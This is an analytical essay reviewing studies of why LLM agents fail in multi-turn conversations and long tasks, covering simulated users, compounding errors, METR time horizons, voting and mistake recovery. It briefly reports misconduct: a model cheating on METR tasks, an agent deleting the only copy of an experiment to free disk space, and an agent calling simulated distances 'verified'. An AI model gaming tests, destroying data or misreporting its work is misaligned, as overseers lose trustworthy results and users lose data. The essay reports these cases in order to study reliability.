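A language model cut each instruction into small units of information and rewrote them as separate messages. The researchers reviewed every set. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the user wants to know how long he will take to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 an hour and that he wants 60. A model that answers at this point will say three hours. Then the user mentions the melting, and the right answer becomes five hours.

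GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the pieces and revealed at most one per turn, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation. The model under test got no warning that more information was coming. The software checked every complete answer, and the conversation ended when one was correct or the pieces ran out. A model could therefore make several attempts when the instruction came in pieces but only one when it came whole, which should have helped it score higher with the pieces.

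In one of these conversations, Llama 3.1 8B had to calculate a total number of calories, and the correct answer was 85,000. The first message contained no details, so the model made up four pastries unrelated to the problem. It understood the user's later messages, but on the fourth turn it was also updating the details it had made up. Its final answer included only the calories for the mini blueberry muffins, which was half of the calculation.

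This is at most partly an error cascade. The model kept working on the pastries it had invented, but its final answer was wrong because it left something out, not because it used a false figure. They may have contributed to the error by cluttering the record.

### Good runs and bad runs

Laban and colleagues ran ten conversations for each model, task and format. They define aptitude as the score at the 90th percentile of those ten, and unreliability as the distance between the 90th and 10th percentiles. The published results give these averages over the 15 models, on a scale from 0 to 100:

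| | Whole | In pieces | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66.5 | 39.6 | −26.9 |
| Good runs (aptitude) | 76.2 | 64.5 | −11.7 |
| Bad runs (10th percentile) | 52.7 | 14.6 | −38.1 |
| Unreliability | 23.5 | 49.9 | +26.4 |

The paper's introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which doesn't match its table of results. On the four kinds of task with right and wrong answers, the average fell from 84% to 49%. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models, fell from 94% to 63%, which is closer to the quoted figures.

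Laban and colleagues report a 16% loss of aptitude and a 112% rise in unreliability. Those percentages have different bases, so they don't show how much each change contributed to the fall in the average score. The contributions can be roughly estimated in points. If the bad runs had dropped by the same 11.7 points as the good ones, the average would have dropped by about that much too, or 43% of the actual fall. The other 57% comes from the bad runs dropping much further than the good ones. Laban and colleagues call the loss of aptitude minor, which seems to understate it.

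Aptitude and unreliability are also coarse measures for tasks that a model either passes or fails. If a model went from ten successes in ten on every task to six in ten, its aptitude would stay at 100 and its unreliability would rise from 0 to 100. An ordinary drop in the success rate can look like a pure loss of reliability, as it did with pass@3 and pass^3 in Claw-Eval. Still, the high aptitude shows that most of the tasks remained possible when the requests were given in pieces.

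### Answering too early

Laban and colleagues propose that a model answers before it has enough information, fills the gaps with assumptions, and then builds on that answer when it should start again. In the programming and arithmetic tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model gave its first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. In the other four kinds of task, models usually answered on the first turn, so this comparison wasn't possible.

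The scoring rule doesn't penalize a wrong early answer, so the low scores suggest that it harms later answers. But models may also wait longer on easier tasks. The comparison could also have a more basic flaw, because a correct first answer ends the conversation. If the researchers measured progress as a share of the turns that took place, such an answer would always fall in the last fifth, and waiting would look helpful even if it made no difference.

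Answer length is better evidence that models hold on to earlier work. Correct programs averaged 668 characters when the model received the whole instruction at once and 850 when it received the instruction in pieces. The extra code may be left over from abandoned assumptions.

Some of the loss looks more like forgetting, which can happen without any earlier mistake. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents on each turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of the model's citations were to the latest documents, compared with 8% to those from the second or third turn.

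The controls test the proposed mechanism more directly. Laban and colleagues ran two models on the four pass-or-fail kinds of task in five formats:

| Format | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per turn | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One new piece per turn, repeating the earlier ones | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

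Both models did nearly as well with all the pieces in one message as with the original instruction, so splitting it lost little information. Repeating the earlier pieces on every turn helped much less than might be expected. GPT-4o still scored 25.6 points lower than with the single message, even though the last message it received contained all the same pieces. The main difference is the earlier conversation, including the model's own replies.

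The final recap supports the same conclusion. It told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, listed all the pieces and asked for another attempt. This rescued 43% of GPT-4o's failed conversations. Giving the model the same list in a new conversation fails only 9.1% of the time overall, so starting again would have rescued at least 78% of the failed conversations. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model for a summary of the request and start a new conversation with it.

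These results show that the earlier conversation does harm, but not which part of it is responsible. The researchers could isolate the effect of the early answer by deleting only that answer from the conversation and letting the model continue.

Two models translated a document about equally well whether they received it whole or two sentences at a time, so having several turns isn't enough to cause the problem. A translator can finish each sentence without revising the previous ones. Telling models that the request might arrive in pieces raised scores by only about 1%.

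Lowering the temperature from one to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when it received the whole instruction at once. When the instruction came in pieces, unreliability fell only from 41.0 to 29.7 points, even with the simulated user's temperature also set to zero. Laban and colleagues attribute the remaining unreliability to tiny differences in early turns that grow as the conversation continues.

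One piece per turn is an extreme case, so they also divided 31 long instructions into two to eight parts. GPT-4o's 10th-percentile score fell from 81 with the whole instruction to 38 with two parts and 19 with eight, so most of the drop came from the first split.

### Newer models

Models released after the original study still showed most of the effect in early 2026. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average accuracy loss of 33%, down from 39% in the original study. On the Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

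The improvement may be smaller than it appears from those figures. According to the article, the new loss is relative to performance with all the pieces in one message, while the original 39% is relative to performance with the whole instruction. Relative to performance with the pieces in one message, the original loss was about 36%.

The rerun predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so it doesn't show whether current models have the problem. One reason to expect less of it is that Astra was far more consistent than earlier OpenAI models in Thinkingbox, where the simulated user also holds back facts until the agent asks for them. But Li and colleagues didn't test the same requests with every fact supplied at the start.

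Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, used its conversation test, MultiChallenge, to find a related weakness in models. They had more trouble editing their earlier responses than recalling information or following instructions. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score, 65.67. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 63.41, barely above GPT-5 Thinking's 63.19.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the problem is a breakdown in communication between user and model, not a lack of ability in the model. They added a component that uses past interactions to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions, which substantially reduced the performance loss. This result fits their explanation but also Laban's, because explicit instructions leave fewer gaps for the model to fill with assumptions.

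Training can remove much of the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to wait for missing information and then answer as they would have answered the complete request. This largely closed the gap on Laban's tasks. The only example answers each model trained on were its own answers to complete requests, so the models evidently had the ability already. The training also made the smallest model named, Llama 3.2 3B, less accurate when all the pieces came in one message.

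### Rewording and personality

Customers who give every detail at once still word their requests differently. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often did worse with reworded instructions, and *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) reports a similar drop. Its 20 tasks cover scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The lighter alterations swap in synonyms, change date formats and reorder the requirements. The heavier ones also rephrase the request, add irrelevant remarks and include corrections partway through.

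Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded on 96.9% of runs with the original requests and 88.1% with the heavier alterations, which is consistent with 155 and 141 successes in 160 runs. The combined score for the heavier alterations includes both reworded requests and requests that the customer corrects midway, which is much like giving a request in pieces. Gupta interprets the drop as brittleness to paraphrasing, but the score can't separate the effects of the two changes. Each agent also had only two runs per task and condition, too few to tell much about its consistency.

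In AgentWorld, Agarwal and colleagues varied the customer's personality instead. They scored each simulated user from 0 to 1 on five traits, such as agreeableness, and turned the scores into written instructions, so that very low agreeableness became "competitive, skeptical, challenging". On one task, an agent's success rate was 50% with one personality and 100% with another. The paper mentions both sixteen runs per combination and 19 simulations in total, so the 50% could mean eight successes in sixteen, which would be good evidence that personality made the difference, or one in two, which would not.

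### Simulated users and real people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users, using the same agent throughout. The simulated users were more cooperative and gave more of their information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change approach quietly, whereas people pushed back. The best simulated user scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to human users, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

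Agents succeeded more often with the simulated users. Tests like τ-bench may therefore leave out the piecemeal requests that Laban and colleagues found so difficult for models. Laban's own simulated user has the opposite flaw, because it never gives more than one piece at a time. Real behaviour probably lies between the two. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had to pass on a complete instruction through a chat revealed all of it only 34% of the time.

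A simulated user can sound unlike a person and still produce realistic success rates. Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by difficulty and compared success rates at each level. When GPT-4o played the customer, the rates differed from those with human customers by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The difference between groups of people was 8.1 points, so by this measure GPT-4o was almost as good a stand-in as another group of people. UserLM-8B, a small model trained to imitate users, did worse, at 14.0 points.

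Other results suggest that more realistic simulated users make tests harder. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a 2026 survey, describes work by Naous and colleagues, who trained simulated users on real conversations and found that assistants performed substantially worse with these users.

An agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

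Seshadri and colleagues then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose three tasks at each level of difficulty, measured by how many times the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user, from zero to five. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had never passed with the simulated user and 39.0% of the time on those it had passed three times in five. They conclude that simulated users make hard tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy.

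Chance explains part of that pattern. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, so it would probably have solved some of the "impossible" tasks in further runs with the simulated user too. With three tasks at each level, one unusual task can also change the result a lot.

The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. All the participants in both experiments were playing a role, so customers with their own money at stake may behave differently.

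## Long tasks with a known method: how small error rates add up

Even an agent that has the whole request and knows the right method can fail a long task by getting one step wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs an error, a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of steps right therefore completes a 100-step task only 36.6% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90.5% of the time.

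Setting p^n equal to one half gives the length at which the agent fails as often as it succeeds:

n = ln(1/2) / ln(p)

If errors are independent and any error fails the task, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. Making a tenth as many errors lets the agent handle tasks about ten times as long.

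Repairing errors has a similar effect. If the agent makes an error on a share e of its n steps and repairs a share r of those errors, its chance of success is (1 − e(1 − r))^n.

| Errors per step | Share repaired | Success over 100 steps | Length at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 36.6% | 69 steps |
| 1% | 30% | 49.5% | 99 steps |
| 1% | 90% | 90.5% | 693 steps |
| 0.1% | none | 90.5% | 693 steps |

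In the failed runs that Qi and colleagues annotated, agents repaired most of the non-critical errors. A calculation that ignores repair can therefore greatly underestimate an agent's chance of completing a long task.

In this formula, an error at one step has no effect on later steps, so there is no error cascade. The formula still produces a large capability-consistency gap. An agent with 99.9% accuracy per step is almost certain to complete a 100-step task at least once in eight runs, but it completes the task in all eight only 44.9% of the time, which is its chance of getting 800 steps right in a row. Evidence for a cascade has to show that one error makes later steps more likely to go wrong.

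### Keeping a running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) looked for such an effect with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters and answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

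Part of the reason is that accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation continued. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, so one wrong total didn't automatically make every later turn wrong. The growing length of the conversation or the errors it contained could have caused the drop.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, in the same format, and chose what share of them would be wrong. They then measured accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, any drop since the first turn had to come from length. When the researchers added errors and kept the length the same, any further drop had to come from the errors.

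Both effects appeared. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect on turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy also fell as the share of wrong answers in that history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it arises because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

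This is strong causal evidence, because the researchers introduced the errors themselves. But the mechanism differs from the one in τ-bench's keyboard exchange, where the first call blocked a later one. In self-conditioning, old errors make new ones more likely even when the new step doesn't use the old result.

Reasoning models did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 when their previous answers were all wrong as when they were all correct. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to seek the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The software also deletes their reasoning from previous turns, and they did not refer to their earlier answers in their new reasoning.

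Showing only the most recent turns helped models without reasoning, because in this task the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. Asking models to recheck their earlier work was less successful, since the checks took up space in the conversation and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors.

Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single reply. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, answering without reasoning, could not manage more than six. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 additions.

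It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of simulated household chores. They looked for agents that repeated their mistakes, but an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to try.

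*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that agents' average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Self-conditioning would produce that drop, but so would harder steps towards the end, and the study's averages don't separate the two.

### A half-life for agents

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the agent works.

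Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. The agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, would then be like the half-life of a radioactive element. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks.

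Under this proposal, the horizon for a success rate q is ln(q)/ln(1/2) times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 as long. Ord thought a constant failure rate would suggest that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures as of October 2026. The last column below applies Ord's rule to each 50% horizon.

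| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 min (21–105) | 95 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 min (32–132) | 114 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 min (24–109) | 110 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 min (52–159) | 124 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 min (27–170) | 232 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 186 min (96–402) | 336 min |

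The 80% horizons of all six models are shorter than Ord's rule predicts, at between a quarter and a tenth of the 50% horizon. The prediction falls inside the interval for four of the models, so most of the individual results are compatible with it. But all six miss in the same direction, although the misses aren't fully independent because the models attempted the same tasks. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had already found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

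The measurements are also becoming less certain. A correction that METR (2026) described in March lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The figures in the table come from the older set of tasks.

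### Whether the failure rate falls during a task

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if κ = 1, falls if κ < 1 and rises if κ > 1. κ was below 1 for every model. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and abandoned the assumption of a constant rate.

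The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. For an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, the curves give very different 99% horizons, even when the second and third below have the same 80% horizon:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 97 minutes | 4 minutes 21 seconds |
| METR's logistic curve | 50 minutes | 47 seconds |
| Weibull curve | 50 minutes | 22 seconds |

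Hamilton found that the logistic and Weibull curves fit the data about equally well, and Ord now calls 99% horizons deeply uncertain. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them would take many more very short tasks and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The ratio of 1/69 is therefore untested, but it is probably too high, since assuming a constant rate already overestimates the 80% horizon.

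Hamilton's result does not establish that agents become less likely to fail as they progress through a task. Suppose an agent has a constant 50% chance of failing each hour on half the tasks and a constant 5% chance on the other half. It will succeed on 72.5% of one-hour tasks, 57.6% of two-hour tasks and 49.1% of three-hour tasks. These combined figures imply a failure rate of 27.5% in the first hour, 20.5% in the second and 14.8% in the third, although the rate doesn't change on any task.

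Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that neither a logistic nor a Weibull curve of this kind can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

Zhao's alternative uses repeated runs. If the failure rate on a task is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing a similar two-hour task once. An agent's pass^2 on one-hour tasks should therefore equal its pass@1 on two-hour tasks, even if some tasks are much harder than others. If the failure rate rises during a task, pass^2 on one-hour tasks should match pass@1 on tasks shorter than two hours.

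In METR's data, the typical match for leading models was at about 79 minutes in the older set of tasks and 86 minutes in the newer one. These figures suggest a rising failure rate, and no model's results clearly supported a falling one. For five leading models in the older set, the evidence for a rising rate held up when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which rules out a shared technical fault within a batch as the explanation. In the newer set, the evidence disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with human testers.

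A rising rate could come from compounding errors, or it could mean that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. METR's data can't show which explanation is right because they don't include the same task at several lengths. Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of one task.

The data show that tasks of similar length differ widely in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of them.

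Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily beyond that. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore made a much smaller advance than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

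### Success across four task lengths

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that success falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict. They gave ten open models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, with three runs of each task in each of two agent set-ups. In the standard set-up, average pass@1 changed as follows:

| Time a person needs | Average pass@1 |
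|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% |

Khanal and colleagues support their argument with two cases. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks. The researchers treat tasks of 30 minutes to two hours as four times as long, so independent errors would give a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33.0%, but the model succeeded on only 22.2%. Mistral Nemo also fell short of the prediction for tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, which they treat as twice as long as the shortest.

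The other results don't support the general claim. On tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts. DeepSeek V3, for example, scored 84.8% against a prediction of 74.5%. On tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, six models did worse than predicted and four did better. The multipliers are also questionable, since a 30-minute task is six times as long as a 5-minute one. With a multiplier of six, the prediction for Qwen3 30B drops to 19.0%, and the model did better than that.

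Khanal and colleagues also report that some models failed before completing the first subtask more often on longer tasks. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that failed this early rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. They see this as a sign that one error leads to others. But an agent that fails at the first subtask has had little time to accumulate errors, so a simpler explanation is that longer tasks are harder from the start.

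How much scores fell as tasks got longer depended heavily on the kind of work. On a scale that gives partial credit for completed subtasks, the average score for software tasks fell from 0.90 at the shortest length to 0.44 at the longest, while document processing barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. Reading many pages takes a person a long time but may require only a few decisions from an agent, so a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length.

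Despite the paper's title, its main results are for pass@1 and partial credit, so they don't show how pass^k changes with task length. The paper reports that the best models' results vary more across long tasks than short ones, by a factor of about 2.5 for DeepSeek V3. Most of that increase follows from the lower success rate. DeepSeek V3's success rate fell from 93.3% to 83.2%, which raises the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), by a factor of 2.2.

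### A million steps without an error

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* concludes that every model must eventually fall below any given level of reliability as tasks get longer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* how far a system can postpone that point by correcting errors at each step.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. At one error per thousand moves, an attempt would contain about a thousand errors.

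For every move, Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a relatively small non-reasoning model. Each call included a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current disk positions and the previous move, but no other history. The model returned the next move and the resulting positions.

The system asked for at least three answers at each step and continued until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

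p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k),

where k is the required lead. With one error per thousand answers and a lead of three, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion votes. All million steps would then come out right about 99.9% of the time. The lead needed to maintain a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but some steps were unusually likely to confuse the model, and one took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce shared errors, the system discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since both often accompanied confused reasoning. The system completed the puzzle without error, but Meyerson and colleagues describe one full run, so its pass^k is unknown.

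By contrast, voting brought only a small improvement in Sinha's running-total task, possibly because the models could see the earlier conversation when they voted, so the same misleading history could affect every vote. Meyerson's system removed the earlier conversation and passed on only a state that had already won a vote.

### Which parts of a customer request could use voting

The puzzle's steps are known in advance, and a short description of the current positions contains everything needed for the next move. Customer requests often lack these properties, because a service agent has to work out which rules apply, and its next step may depend on something the customer hasn't mentioned yet. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and tested only its execution. They report promising early results with a system that also divides up the task itself when multiplying large numbers, but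 that problem still has a single checkable answer.

Some parts of a customer request are more like the puzzle. Once an agent has the relevant records, it can calculate a refund or check a booking against a rule several times. A proposed database change has fixed fields, so software can compare several versions exactly. The vote must come before the change is made, because repeating the change itself could issue the same refund three times. Messages to customers are harder to compare, since two good replies may use different words.

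Voting also helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any other. If it favours a wrong answer, voting makes the error more consistent. In the quality-control tasks of Peng and colleagues, agents chose correctly only 19% of the time when the right choice was not to continue. If an agent had that success rate on a single decision, requiring a three-vote lead would lower the rate to about 1%.

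Customer-service tasks are also usually too short for small, independent errors to explain most failures. A typical Thinkingbox task takes four to nine actions. An agent with 99% accuracy per action would complete even a nine-action task 91.4% of the time, but Claude Opus 5's pass@1 was 66.5%. If independent errors were the only cause and all tasks were equally hard, Claude Opus 5 would almost never fail the same task twenty times in a row, but it did so on 106 of the 507 tasks.

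## TRAVERSE: what happens after an agent's first mistake

The repair formula takes the share of errors an agent repairs as given and assumes that one error doesn't lead to another. Researchers can measure that share and test that assumption using real runs in which the wrong steps are marked. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 such runs and released TRAVERSE, a benchmark of annotated runs.

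Of these runs, 1,851 are tasks in a text terminal, 565 are repairs to real software and 102 are analyses of biological data. The paper calls the terminal tasks "computer use", but the agents type commands and never click on a screen. The terminal and software runs come from 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

### What counts as a mistake

A step is a mistake if it meets three conditions. The agent must commit to a decision in its reasoning or action, not merely read something. The decision must be wrong given what the agent knew at that point. It must also send the task "away from any path that could still solve it".

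Taken literally, the last condition makes recovery impossible, yet 343 of the runs with a marked mistake succeeded. Rahman and colleagues allow for this by saying that a later step can offset a mistake. The annotators must therefore have marked steps that led away from a solution without ruling it out. They had to judge how far a step must lead away to count as a mistake, and the recovery rate depends on that judgement.

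How often a study finds mistakes depends heavily on what it counts as a mistake. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) annotated 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, which also supplied the terminal tasks for TRAVERSE. The two studies share five models, so some runs may be in both. Zhao and colleagues counted any problematic step as an error and found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one, while Rahman and colleagues report a mistake in only 23% of successful terminal runs. Zhao and colleagues also marked a decisive error in every failed run, whereas 43% of failed terminal runs in TRAVERSE's source data have no identifiable first mistake.

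Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was. For the biology runs, the annotation screen showed the correct answer and a model's suggestions, which may have steered both people towards the same step. The labels for the other steps in the terminal and software runs came from two earlier datasets, which the team checked and standardized.

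Two Gemini models supplied the remaining labels. They sorted mistakes by type, decided whether each was new or a consequence of an earlier one, and judged whether the agent had noticed it. Their agreement was 0.66 on broad families of mistakes and 0.30 on the narrowest types. The recovery rate is based on human labels and test results, while the rate of noticing is based on a model's judgment. Rahman and colleagues describe their findings on both as "directional".

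### One run from mistake to failure

In a run described by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder in which the program git records changes. At step 2, the agent tried to move into the repository, but the command failed without printing anything. A successful move also prints nothing, and the agent assumed the command had worked.

By step 6, the agent had settled on the wrong folder. It wrote every page of the site there without seeing an error. At step 23, it tried to record the finished work in git. Git returned an error because the folder was not a repository, and the run failed.

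This is a clear error cascade. The pages may have been perfectly good, but they were in the wrong place because of step 2.

### How often runs recover

Of the runs with a marked mistake, 30.5% still completed their task. The paper's counts imply that runs without one succeeded about 58% of the time. Both averages hide a large difference between the two main kinds of work:

| | Software repair | Terminal tasks |
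|---|---|---|
| Runs with a marked mistake | 259 of 565 | 829 of 1,851 |
| Wrong steps in each such run, on average | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| Success after a marked mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Success without one (implied by the published shares) | about 76% | about 51% |

The overall recovery rate is low mainly because nearly three quarters of the runs with mistakes come from terminal tasks. If software and terminal tasks had equal weight, the rate would be about 46%.

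Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A software agent can run the project's tests, which may expose a mistake that the agent's reasoning missed and then confirm that the fix works. Terminal tasks often have no such check, and the website run had none.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't rule out others. The terminal tasks were harder for these agents, which failed about half of them even without a marked mistake. The step labels also came from different datasets, so the mistakes marked in software may have been milder. A marked mistake in software lowered the success rate by only about four points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each one led away from every solution. A better experiment would give agents the same tasks with and without access to the tests.

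A run that recovers from a mistake may still have done damage. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the run still passed its test. Between 3 and 14 successful runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which Gemini model did the checking. That is at most about 1% of all successes.

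### Whether agents notice

In 38.5% of runs where the agent made a first mistake, it never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong. When it did, it was usually responding to an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one in seven runs.

Rahman and colleagues describe a "failure signature" with three parts. The agent doesn't recover (69.5% of the runs), doesn't notice its mistake (38.5%), and keeps acting or declares the task done (72.6%). All three occur together in 13.7% of the runs, less often than the 19% or so expected if they were unrelated. This is because software agents often overlook their mistakes but succeed anyway, whereas terminal agents usually notice their mistakes but remain stuck.

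Noticing a mistake made almost no difference to recovery. Software agents recovered 76% of the time whether they noticed or not. Terminal agents recovered 18% of the time when they noticed and 16% when they didn't.

Zhao and colleagues seem to find the opposite. Agents responded to at least one sign of an error in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. But for failed runs they counted only responses made before recovery became impossible, which had happened by about step 12 in half of these runs. Successful runs have no such cutoff, so agents had longer to respond. An agent may also respond to the wrong problem. In 24% of failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing something that wasn't the cause.

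The record of a run often contains the evidence an agent needs to notice its mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents answering research questions together. In the 88 question-answering runs, the error first occurred at a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of all 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those, the agents either never mentioned the evidence or acknowledged it and carried on. One agent remarked that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

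We can infer little from the 88% figure about how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the Villanova University team studied only failed runs. Runs in which an agent uses the evidence to correct itself will often succeed and so be left out of the sample. This selection also helps explain why no response in these runs fully removed the error.

The labels are also less certain than human ones. Claude annotated each run, and the team had no second set of human annotations to compare with Claude's labels. In 59% of the 88 question-answering runs, Claude placed the origin of the fault within one step of the decisive mistake that people had previously marked. Some disagreement is legitimate because the origin and the decisive mistake are defined slightly differently.

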